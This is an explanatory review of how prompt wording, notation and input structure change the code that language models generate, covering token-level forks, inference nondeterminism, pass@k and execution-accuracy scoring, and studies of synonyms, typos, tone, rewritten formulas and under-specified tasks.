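# How Prompt Wording and Input Structure Change the Code That Language Models Generate

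## How a model turns a prompt into code, and how the code is scored

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and extends it piece by piece, following patterns it learned from very large collections of writing and source code. Programmers use these models to write software by describing a program in ordinary language, and the model returns code.

The code a model generates depends on the wording of the prompt as well as its meaning. Given two descriptions that any programmer would treat as equivalent, a model may write one program that works and another that crashes. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, which is a change in the model's output or score when the prompt changes but the task does not. It matters both to people who use the code and to people who compare models. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking the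 answers) usually gives every model each task in a single wording, so the score depends on the wording as well as the model.

### What a prompt contains

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases. A prompt for it, about a small invented database of singers and concerts, might run like this:

```
Write one SQLite query that answers the last question below.

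Tables:
singer(singer_id, name, country, age)
concert(concert_id, title, year, singer_id)
concert.singer_id points to singer.singer_id

Example question: Which concerts took place in 2014?
Example query: SELECT title FROM concert WHERE year = 2014;

Example question: How many singers come from France?
Example query: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer WHERE country = 'France';

Question: What is the name of the youngest singer?

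Reply with the query alone, without any explanation.
```

The opening line is the instruction. It names the database engine, SQLite, because engines differ in the functions they offer. Naming the engine does not always help. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, found that a system built on GPT-3.5 used YEAR(), a MySQL function that SQLite lacks, although its prompt specified SQLite. The schema follows the instruction and describes the database's tables, columns and links. Two solved examples and the question come next, and the closing line sets the output format.

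Benchmark authors write most of this text once, as a prompt template, and a script inserts each task's data into it. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that spans several SQL dialects, and *Are Diffusion Language Models Good Database Analysts?* (2026) use nearly the same instructions, including the requirement that the query return only what the question asks for, so a quirk of wording can affect scores in more than one study. The diffusion-model template also includes an instruction to take a deep breath and requires the query to be in a marked SQL block between a pair of answer tags. A script that reads only that block will miss a correct query printed anywhere else.

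The singer prompt is a few-shot prompt because it includes a few solved examples. Without them, it would be a zero-shot prompt. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before its answer, as both of those benchmark templates do.

A meaning-preserving edit to a prompt leaves the set of correct answers the same. "Name the youngest singer" is such an edit because the same queries correctly answer both it and the original question. "Give the name and age of the youngest singer" changes the task, since the correct result now has two columns, so the model's query should change too. Only meaning-preserving edits can reveal prompt sensitivity. Paraphrasing can easily change the task by accident, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SQLStructEval*, checked machine-written paraphrases by hand and removed any that altered the selected columns, filters, ordering or limits.

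### Why structured code is strict

Structured code must fit a given schema, grammar or interface. A database query, for example, must use the database's existing column names, whereas someone writing a free-standing Python function can name its variables freely. If the column is `name` and the model writes `singer_name`, the database returns an error and no rows, even if the rest of the query is correct. Other examples of structured code are SPARQL, a query language for linked data; Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers and networks; and unit tests in a set format.

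In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) gave 458 Terraform tasks to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran Terraform's own checks on the output. Of the 458 scripts, 288 failed. The checks logged 774 errors, of which 94.5% were schema violations and only 1.5% were syntax errors. In 326 cases the script used an argument that the resource does not allow, and in 140 it left out a required one.

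Later models still fail the same checks. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 failed mostly by referring to a resource that the file never declares, in scenarios that combined private networks with encryption keys. The references were sensible in intent but made the scripts invalid.

SQL shows the same pattern. In Shen and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, schema errors caused 81.2% of the failures among queries that would not run, and syntax errors caused the other 18.8%. In *BIRD-Persona* (2026), 16.4% of the SQL from Google's Gemma-4-26B failed to execute, most often because of syntax errors or columns that do not exist. The same model's code for pandas, a Python library for data tables, failed 9.8% of the time. Gemma was the only model in that comparison to do worse in SQL, so the gap reflects Gemma more than the two languages.

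A wrong name does not always cause an error. When a query puts a non-existent column name in double quotation marks, SQLite may treat the name as text. `SELECT "singer_name" FROM singer` then runs without an error and returns the text `singer_name` once for every row.

### One token at a time

A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

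p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At temperatures above 0, the software draws the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. "Temperature 0" is shorthand for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In both cases, the software appends the new token to the text, and the model computes the next step from the longer text.

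This last point is what lets a small cause have a large effect. Suppose that a model has answered the singer question as far as `SELECT name FROM singer`, and that two continuations hold practically all of the probability. The token ORDER, at 0.51, leads to `ORDER BY age LIMIT 1`, which sorts the singers by age and keeps the top row. The token WHERE, at 0.49, leads to `WHERE age = (SELECT MIN(age) FROM singer)`, which finds the lowest age and then looks up who has it. With only two candidates and T = 1, softmax reduces to

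p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the difference between the two logits, also known as the log-odds. Here d = ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. Now somebody rewords the question, and the new words happen to move the log-odds by 0.1 against ORDER. That makes d = −0.06 and p = 0.485.

Under greedy decoding, the rewording changes every answer from sorting the table to using the subquery. Under sampling at temperature 1, it lowers the share of sorting answers only from 51% to 48.5%, a difference nobody would notice without hundreds of runs. At temperatures in between, the effect is intermediate. At T = 0.2, for example, the share drops from 55% to 43%.

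Whatever leads the model to choose a different token, every later token builds on that choice. After ORDER the model must write BY and a column, while after WHERE it must write a condition, so the two texts are unlikely to converge again. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The task was to order a list of jobs by a scheduling rule. Given the original description, the model put all the jobs into a priority queue, which returns the smallest item first. When the description stated the same rule with irregular capitalization, the model wrote a simulation that advances a clock and checks at each moment which jobs are waiting.

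A rewording does this only where the model is close to undecided. If the sorting answer had started at 0.99, the same push of 0.1 would have taken it to 0.989. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this property of softmax directly, though for random disturbances rather than rewordings. They ran identical prompts 50 times on four open models and four types of accelerator chip and recorded the token probabilities. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities changed noticeably only between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, and barely at all near 0 or 1. Much of a program consists of tokens that are almost certain, such as the BY after ORDER, so a small edit can change the output at only a few points, though a change at any of them can redirect the rest of the program.

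A fork's effect on the score depends on how often each branch leads to correct code. Suppose the sorting query is right 90% of the time and the subquery version 40%. The rewording then lowers the expected success rate from 65.5% to about 64.3% when sampling at temperature 1, but from 90% to 40% under greedy decoding. Over a whole benchmark, rewording will tip some forks towards the better branch and others towards the worse, so the average changes much less than the results on single tasks, unless the rewording consistently favours one kind of branch.

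### The same prompt, run twice

At any temperature above 0, a model samples each run separately, so running the same prompt twice will often produce different programs. These differences are sampling noise. Greedy decoding should remove them, but on hosted models it generally does not.

The same prompt can produce slightly different logits because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the differences in ordinary text generation to batching, rather than to parallel threads on the graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. A server processes many users' prompts together, and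 the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The batch size depends on the server's traffic, so it can differ between two runs of the same prompt.

To see how much this matters, the laboratory sent a large open Qwen3 model the same request, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. The texts first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the laboratory replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

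Making inference deterministic slows SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Some models don't let the user set the temperature to 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not expose the temperature setting, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, reports that some reasoning models do not accept a value of 0.

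The noise between repeated runs looks larger when one counts different outputs than when one counts verdicts that flip between right and wrong. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), four models were asked to identify the faulty lines in Java programs, 13 times each at temperature 0, and they gave at least two different sets of lines for 42% to 87% of the programs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran small open models on thousands of phrasings of school mathematics questions with greedy decoding, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally often in each direction. More repeats turn up more flips. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models that operate particle-physics software, ran its tasks five times on ten locally served models, and 49 of the 280 model-task pairs changed verdict at least once.

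Overall scores vary little between runs. The same ten models' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 210 low-level numerical programming tasks five times at temperature 0.8, a fairly random setting, and the model solved 20 to 26 of them each time, or 10% to 12%.

These figures set the baseline for any claim about prompts. Suppose a study rewords 164 coding prompts and three of the resulting programs switch between passing and failing. If code behaves like the mathematics questions, a second greedy run of the unchanged prompts could have produced as many switches. A study can control for this by running the original and reworded prompts equally often and comparing the spread of results for each, with a statistical test where the gap is small. Many papers report only one run per prompt, so readers cannot tell a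 modest wording effect from variation caused by server load.

### Pass@1, pass@k and execution accuracy

Ordinary functions are usually scored with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They chose not to compare a program's text with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job.

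Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which the model's first program passes all tests. Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. Papers use the term for programs produced in different ways: *KernelGenBench* draws a single sample at temperature 0.8, while others use greedy decoding. The fork example shows why rewording a prompt can affect the two scores quite differently.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, one generates n programs for a task, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to pick b things out of a, the estimate for the task is

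1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k programs that contain no correct one. With 10 programs, 3 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 all-wrong picks among C(10, 5) = 252, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

Chen and colleagues warn that substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. With a rate of 0.3 and k = 5, the result is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. Such estimates are too low on average because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, so underestimating p raises that term more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

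Pass@k is a poor measure of prompt sensitivity when k is large. If a rewording cuts the chance of a correct program from 0.5 to 0.3, pass@1 falls by 20 percentage points, but pass@10 falls only from 99.9% to 97.2%. Pass@10 suits a user who can test ten candidates and keep one that works. Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

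To score a generated database query, evaluators run it and a reference query written by a person, then compare the results. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries whose results match the reference results. This measure rightly ignores differences in how queries are written, but it can count a wrong query as correct or a correct one as wrong.

A test that compares query results can accept a query that is right only by luck. The two queries for the youngest singer return the same name as long as one singer alone has the lowest age. If two singers share that age, the sorting query returns one of them, while the subquery version returns both. If a singer's age is missing, the sorting query returns that singer, because SQLite sorts missing values first.

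Scoring can also reject a good query because the reference is wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts audit two standard benchmarks. They found faulty questions or reference queries in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counts the kindergarten. After the experts corrected 100 examples from the larger BIRD development set, some of the 16 retested systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. When the reference query is wrong, a paraphrase that leads a model to the literal, correct reading of the question counts as a loss in an experiment on wording.

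All these scores measure whether the code is correct, not whether it changed. Code often changes while its correctness stays the same. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct. They differed in variable names, layout and comments. The scheduling programs that Liu and colleagues print differ far more deeply, but both look likely to fail their tests. As printed, one ignores the times at which jobs arrive, and the other never stops because it never removes a finished job from its list. A study that counts altered programs will therefore report much more prompt sensitivity than a study that counts failed tests, even on the same outputs. An unchanged score also doesn't prove that a change of form was harmless, since the sorting query keeps passing until two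 singers in the table have the same age.

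## Changes in wording and notation

### Where the push comes from

In the singer example, a rewording moved the log-odds between two tokens by 0.1, which changed the whole query under greedy decoding. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers an explanation for such shifts. A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The final list determines the probability of every possible next token. Two prompts with the same meaning but different words start this calculation at different points, h₀ and h₁, and the paper examines how far apart their outputs can be.

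For small steps, calculus supplies an approximation called the first-order Taylor expansion. If π(y | h) is the probability that the next token is y, then

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

Here Δh is the difference h₁ − h₀. The gradient g lists how fast the log-probability of y rises as each number in h₀ rises. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such a sum can never exceed the product of the two lists' lengths, which gives an upper bound:

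|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The length ‖Δh‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δh. If a model represented two equivalent prompts almost identically, ‖Δh‖ would be close to zero and the prompts would have to produce nearly the same probabilities.

If a hidden state has only two numbers, with g = (0.3, 0.4) and Δh = (0.2, −0.1), the change in log-probability is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, while the bound is 0.5 × 0.224 = 0.112. A step of the same length in the direction of g would change the log-probability by the full 0.112. The push in the singer example is the difference between two such changes, one for ORDER and one for WHERE. A rewording therefore changes the model's preference between the two tokens when it moves the hidden state in a direction that changes their log-probabilities by different amounts.

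Liu and Chu measured both factors of the bound in 11 small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They put 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice sets and one set of open instructions into 12 equivalent templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly did the opposite, moving pictures of the same kind of object closer together in its first three stages. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts out, so the outputs need not agree.

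The measurements only partly support that conclusion. A high upper bound allows a large change but does not guarantee one, as the two-number example shows. The approximation also holds only for small steps, and a distance of 70 may not be small. In another experiment, forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity. Some reduction was to be expected, because this removes the difference that the later layers would have worked on. The correlation with behaviour is more informative. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure from 0 to 1 of how much a model's answers vary across equivalent prompts. But each family had only two or three models, and no test involved code. The formula also covers only a single next token, whereas a program has hundreds.

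In the same experiments, typing errors in one to three words moved Qwen1.5-4B's hidden state the most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Typos probably have the largest effect because the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into different tokens. In most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did.

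### Synonyms for key words

The first studies on code tested collections of small edits to prompts. ReCode, a 2022 benchmark, altered both the descriptions and the partial code in prompts and relied on people to judge whether the edits preserved the meaning. NLPerturbator later identified 18 categories of natural variation from the literature and a survey of professionals. In one of its examples, repeating the word "it" made the model StarCoder write incorrect code.

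*Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (Jo, Engelmann and Choi, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could still solve coding exercises after a few words were replaced with synonyms. GPT-4o first solved 63% of 1,191 exercises from the programming site LeetCode. The researchers took 750 that it had solved, had GPT-4o replace the one, two or three most important words in each with synonyms, and asked for the code again. GPT-4o solved 694 of the 750 with one word replaced, 682 with two and 680 with three, so a single synonym accounted for most of the loss. Results were similar in a smaller check on 25 questions, for which the researchers chose the synonyms by hand.

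The 7% loss probably overestimates the synonym's effect. The test used only the 750 exercises that GPT-4o had already solved, so its score could only fall. Suppose it solves a fifth of them only three times in four. It would then fail about 38 exercises when asked the unchanged question again, two-thirds of the 56 it failed after one synonym change. The design also leaves out the other 441 exercises, some of which GPT-4o might have solved with a new wording.

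The authors interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o recalls solutions instead of reasoning, and point out that it also did worse on newer exercises of medium and high difficulty. The word frequencies give this interpretation little support. Accuracy fell from 100% to 95% when the synonym was more common than the original word, and to 92% when it was rarer. If the model depended heavily on familiar phrasing, the gap between those two accuracies should be wider.

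*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms also significantly lowered scores on general language tasks in nearly all models. Changing sentence structure had mixed effects and occasionally raised scores.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, compared ten kinds of edits to the 164 HumanEval prompts, using 12,834 variants. Some edits changed function names or the number of examples. Five open models of about 7 billion parameters each wrote ten programs per variant at temperature 0.8. The table gives pass@1, in percent, for edits to the problem description alone.

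| Model | Original | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 68.0 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 54.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 22.0 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| CodeGen 7B | 21.8 | 18.7 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| InCoder 7B | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Averaged over all ten kinds of edits, the scores fell by 1 to 3.6 percentage points. Whole-sentence paraphrase lowered the two strongest models' scores the most, though the paraphrases may not always have preserved the task. GPT-4o wrote them, and in the paper's example it changed a request for the numbers from 0 "upto n inclusive" to a request for numbers from 0 to n. The examples in the prompt still show that n is included, but a model has to infer this from them.

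When GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions to fit the function signature and examples more closely, CodeLlama's score rose from 22.0% to 41.7%, while the scores of the other four models fell. CodeLlama's gain looks more like an error than an effect of wording.

Wang and colleagues stress instead the average size of the change in a task's pass rate, up or down. It was 12.8 points for DeepSeek and 2.8 for InCoder, and they conclude that stronger models tend to fluctuate more. Sampling noise alone can produce figures of this size. If a model solves a task half the time and writes ten programs for each of two identical prompts, the number of correct programs will differ by 1.8 on average, or 18 points. If it almost never solves the task, both numbers will be close to zero. InCoder's pass@1 was 8%, so it had little room to fluctuate.

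The same problem affects their search for the best phrasing of each task. DeepSeek's pass@1 rises from 68.0% on the original prompts to an average of 75.4% when only the best variant of each task is counted. But if a model solved ten variants of a task equally well, each half the time, and each variant were scored on ten programs, the highest of the ten scores would still average about 7.4 out of 10. Some phrasings may well suit a model better, but this comparison cannot show that without a second run of the winning variant.

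Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, included repeated runs of the unaltered prompt. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024 or early 2025, at temperature 0 with five runs per prompt. They edited the prompts with increasing amounts of keyboard typos, dictionary synonyms and machine-written paraphrases. They then compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent code by its grammatical structure, on a scale where 1 means identical. They did not check whether the code worked.

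For unaltered prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had similarity scores of about 0.9, so even these models' code varied slightly between runs. Typos lowered similarity steadily, to about 0.3 when they replaced 60% of the characters, which is far more than in real prompts. Synonyms and paraphrases caused a sharp initial drop and then a slow decline. As more words were replaced with synonyms, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini fell to just under 0.5, while Gemini stayed above 0.6. The initial drop matches the result for GPT-4o, where the first synonym also accounted for most of the effect.

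In Wang and colleagues' table, a few typos reduce performance no more than synonyms do, and they affect the strongest models less than paraphrasing does. The large effects in *Code Roulette* come from corrupting much of the text. Typos changed the hidden state most in Liu and Chu's measurements, so a larger internal change does not always mean more failed tests.

The effect of rewording also depended on the kind of task. Paleyes and colleagues used 20 well-known LeetCode exercises, 20 that LeetCode published in March 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 22 open-ended tasks of their own. Code for the well-known exercises changed least at every amount of rewording. Similarity fell below 0.5 for the new exercises only after edits to half the prompt, but it fell that far for the open-ended tasks after edits to only a tenth. Even unaltered prompts gave a similarity of only 0.7 on the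 open-ended tasks, because such tasks have many reasonable solutions.

This complicates the argument that sensitivity to synonyms is a sign of memorisation. A model that has seen an exercise many times may need only a few of the original words to reproduce the usual solution, in which case synonyms should do less harm. Old exercises are therefore a poor way to measure how wording affects new tasks.

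### Emotional and personal tone

In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) study how requests for the same function can differ in tone. They contrast a request to implement the longest increasing subsequence with a message from someone who is stuck on it at 2 a.m. and wants ideas. Their method, PromptSE, combines eight emotional states, such as calm, excited and frustrated, with personality profiles that set technical outlook, experience and collaboration style. A DeepSeek model rewrote each HumanEval description 30 times at each of three strengths, keeping the function signatures, which made 14,760 variants. Fourteen open models of up to 34 billion parameters then each wrote 16 programs per prompt at temperature 0.2.

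For each prompt, PromptSE computes the share of programs that pass, giving more weight to programs to which the model assigned a higher probability. The stability of a task at rewriting strength d is

E(d) = 1 − average |score of original − score of variant|

and the summary figure for a model, averaged over tasks, is

AUC-E = (E(0.1) + 4 E(0.2) + E(0.3)) / 9

The paper describes AUC-E as a scale from 0 to 1, but the weights add up to 6, so a perfectly stable model would score 6/9, or 0.667. The published range of 0.404 to 0.646 therefore corresponds to a stability of about 0.61 to 0.97.

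Tone affected results, but the strength of the rewriting barely mattered. The absolute change in pass rate averaged 7.8 percentage points at the lightest strength, 8.2 at the middle one and 7.8 at the strongest. If tone caused most of the change, tripling the strength should have increased it. A nearly constant change of 8 points is more consistent with a drop that any rewrite causes, or with noise in the original prompt's score, which is used in every comparison.

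When prompts used agitated and negative wording, the probabilities that some models, particularly the Qwen family, assigned to their programs matched less closely how often the programs were correct. This matters for tools that rank candidate programs by probability.

### The same formula in another form

It can be debatable whether a paraphrase in ordinary language preserves the meaning, but an equation can be rewritten in a form that is certainly equivalent. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, kept the English text of a prompt fixed and rewrote only its formula, using rules such as adding the same number to both sides of an equation. For a prompt asking for all b-digit numbers that are also a b-th power, GPT-4o's program behaved differently when the condition was written as x + b =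 a^b + b instead of x = a^b.

The full set has 52 prompts, from differential equations to formal specifications, and about 4,000 rewritten versions, each made by applying rules one to five times. The models had to answer in C. A program counted as correct if its output matched a reference program's on 100 random inputs. Syntactic robustness is the share of rewritten versions that lead to a correct program.

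On the 33 prompts of the main comparison, every model became less robust as the number of rewriting steps grew. GPT-4o's robustness averaged 83.9%, or 87.4% with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. With that instruction, GPT-4o lost about 3.5 points per rewriting step, while GPT-3.5 lost 9.5.

The largest difference was between prompts that ask the model to copy a formula into code, such as computing a force from the law of gravitation, and prompts that require mathematical work first, such as integrating that law to find the work done in moving a body. Robustness averaged 83.8% for the copying prompts and 42.9% for the reasoning prompts. Part of that gap exists because the reasoning prompts were harder even in their original form. Rewriting lowered performance by about 30% on the reasoning prompts and 8% on the copying prompts.

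Some failures also had little to do with mathematics. About 150 of Llama 3.1 70B's programs and about 600 of CodeLlama's did not process the user's input. Both models often answered in C++ or Python instead of C.

The remedy is a program that simplifies the formula before the model receives it. It moves all terms of an equation to one side and repeatedly cancels redundant additions, multiplications and divisions. This raised average robustness from 54.1% to 74.4%, roughly the level of the original formulas. The evaluation is somewhat circular, because the simplifier removes the kind of clutter that the rewriting rules added. People seldom add clutter such as a factor of 7 on both sides of a condition when they ask for code, although formulas produced by other software can contain it.

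The newest model in the study, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini from 2025, was much more robust. The researchers also built attacks that choose the most damaging rewriting rules, and the strongest one reduced GPT-3.5's robustness on the reasoning prompts to an average of 14.6%. Five steps of the same attack reduced o4-mini's by 1.95%. o4-mini took about four times as long as GPT-4o to answer, which fits the idea that a model with time to work on a formula can simplify it first.

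### How many words it takes

The studies described so far change the prompt by a set amount and measure how much worse the code gets. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) instead look for the smallest change that makes the code incorrect. They tested Codex, Llama 2, Falcon 7B and Gemini Pro 1.0, all from 2023 or earlier, so their numbers are out of date, but the method applies to any model.

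It uses two distances. Suppose a task description has reworded versions at distances 1, 2 and 4 from the original, by some measure of how far apart two sentences are. The model's code still behaves correctly for the versions at 1 and 2 but not for the one at 4. The minimal distance to failure is 4, the distance of the nearest version that fails. The maximal safe distance is 2, the distance of the farthest version that succeeds with no failure nearer to the original. In symbols, for a task t,

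Δ(t) = min { ‖x, t‖ : the model fails on x }

∇(t) = max { ‖x, t‖ : the model succeeds on x and on every version nearer to t }

For images, the safe distance and the failure distance are equal, because one can always change a pixel by a smaller amount. Words can only be replaced whole, so sentences can have a gap between the last success and the first failure. Paul and colleagues prove that the safe distance never exceeds the failure distance and that no version of a sentence lies strictly between them. A model's robustness is the pair of averages of these two distances over all tasks.

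The search runs as follows for each task:

1. Generate reworded versions by replacing up to five words with words that a standard table of word similarities, GloVe, lists as close neighbours.
2. Compute each version's distance from the original and sort the versions from nearest to farthest.
3. Ask the model for code from the original description, then from each version in turn.
4. Stop at the first version whose code behaves differently, and record its distance and that of the last success.
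5. If no version fails, generate more and continue.

With the stopping rule, the search needed about 15 requests to the model per task, although the average task had 236 versions. On 900 Java tasks, the first failure came after two to three replaced words on average. Robustness fell as the reference solutions grew more complex, and it was lower for multi-threading, regular expressions and data structures than for arrays and strings.

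Gemini Pro ranked as the most robust model, with an average failure distance of 0.53 on one measure, compared with 0.51 for Codex and about 0.40 for Llama 2 and Falcon. The ranking is not firm, because only one of the ten distance measures showed a significant difference between Gemini Pro and all three other models. The tests also found no significant difference between Codex and Llama 2, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.11 gap between their averages and error margins of about 0.01.

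Replacing two to three words can change a prompt more than it sounds, because many of the replacements are not synonyms. GloVe places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so its neighbours for "character" include "protagonist" and "portrayed". One altered prompt reads "Notes a Java program to replace same depending character with another character." The paper includes such sentences on purpose because people make mistakes, but a failure on this one is little evidence of sensitivity to equivalent wordings.

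The search compares the new program with the one the model wrote for the original description, not with a known correct solution, so a rewording that repairs a faulty program also counts as a failure. Random variation in the model's output can also end a search. If two identical requests gave programs that behave differently 7% of the time, a search over rewordings that had no effect would stop after about 14 of them on average, close to the 15 requests that the search actually needed.

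### Whether better models are steadier

Published results seem to disagree on whether stronger models cope better with rewording. If they do, the problem will shrink as models improve. Ma and colleagues compared pass@1 with AUC-E across their 14 models and found a rank correlation of −0.433, meaning that the better models were if anything less stable. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.122), and they concluded that performance and stability are largely decoupled. By contrast, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report from 132,000 prompt variants that higher average performance goes with lower variance, which they call a scaling law.

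These studies measure different things. Each data point for Ma and colleagues is a model. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, each is one of 12,000 instructions in 11 wordings, and the fitted line is

mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70, which means that the line accounts for 70% of the variation in the mean scores. It shows that an instruction with high scores on average also has similar scores across its wordings. That is a statement about easy and hard instructions. It does not follow that a strong model is steadier than a weak one, just as the fact that easy exams produce similar marks does not show that good students are consistent.

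The pattern is also partly arithmetic. Suppose a model passes a task under a fraction p of its wordings. Two wordings drawn at random then give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 9.5% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Among instructions that models mostly handle well, a higher mean score therefore brings a lower spread almost automatically.

At very low pass rates the relation reverses, because a model that fails nearly every task has few passes to lose when a prompt is reworded. Ma and colleagues tested 14 models with pass@1 from about 3% to 82%, so some were in this range. The most stable had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers note that their smallest models combined low pass rates with small changes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass@1, 82%, and about the lowest stability. A floor effect cannot explain this, so the negative correlation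 between performance and stability may be partly genuine. With only 14 models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.875 to 0.249. It includes both a strong negative relation and a weak positive one, so the result does not establish that performance and stability are independent.

Sources disagree on whether larger models are more sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity*, a web summary of the 132,000-variant study, states that they are, while *Same Meaning, Different Scores* found no consistent relation with size. The performance of o4-mini dropped only slightly on rewritten formulas, which suggests that a model can become steady once it solves nearly all of a set of tasks. A fair test would compare a strong and a weak model on tasks that each solves equally often, so that both have the same room to vary.

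Xie and colleagues also found that domain-specific terms and explicit instructions in prompts were associated with lower variance. A program that rewrites prompts to include them cut the variance in code generation by 40.7%. However, explicit instructions can add requirements that the original prompt left out, so the reduction may come from the added information as much as from the wording.

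## Missing, redundant and misleading information in the task description

Researchers can separate the effect of information from that of wording by removing information on purpose and comparing the damage with that of rewording alone. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, testing ten models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on two benchmarks that describe their tasks very differently.

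Each of HumanEval's 164 prompts consists of a function signature and a docstring (a short description inside the function), which averages 231 characters. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests. Its prompts contain a full description, a list of constraints on the input, a specification of the input and output formats, and several samples with their answers. Akli and colleagues used 1,055 of these problems and had GPT-5-mini edit every prompt in three ways:

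- It removed one constraint, such as a bound, a sorting rule or a condition on the input. A request to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list became a request to insert it into the list.
- It made the words vaguer while keeping every constraint. "Sort" became "arrange", and the function `intersperse(numbers, delimeter)` became `place_between(items, filler)`.
- It added formatting noise, such as typos, broken brackets and lost indentation.

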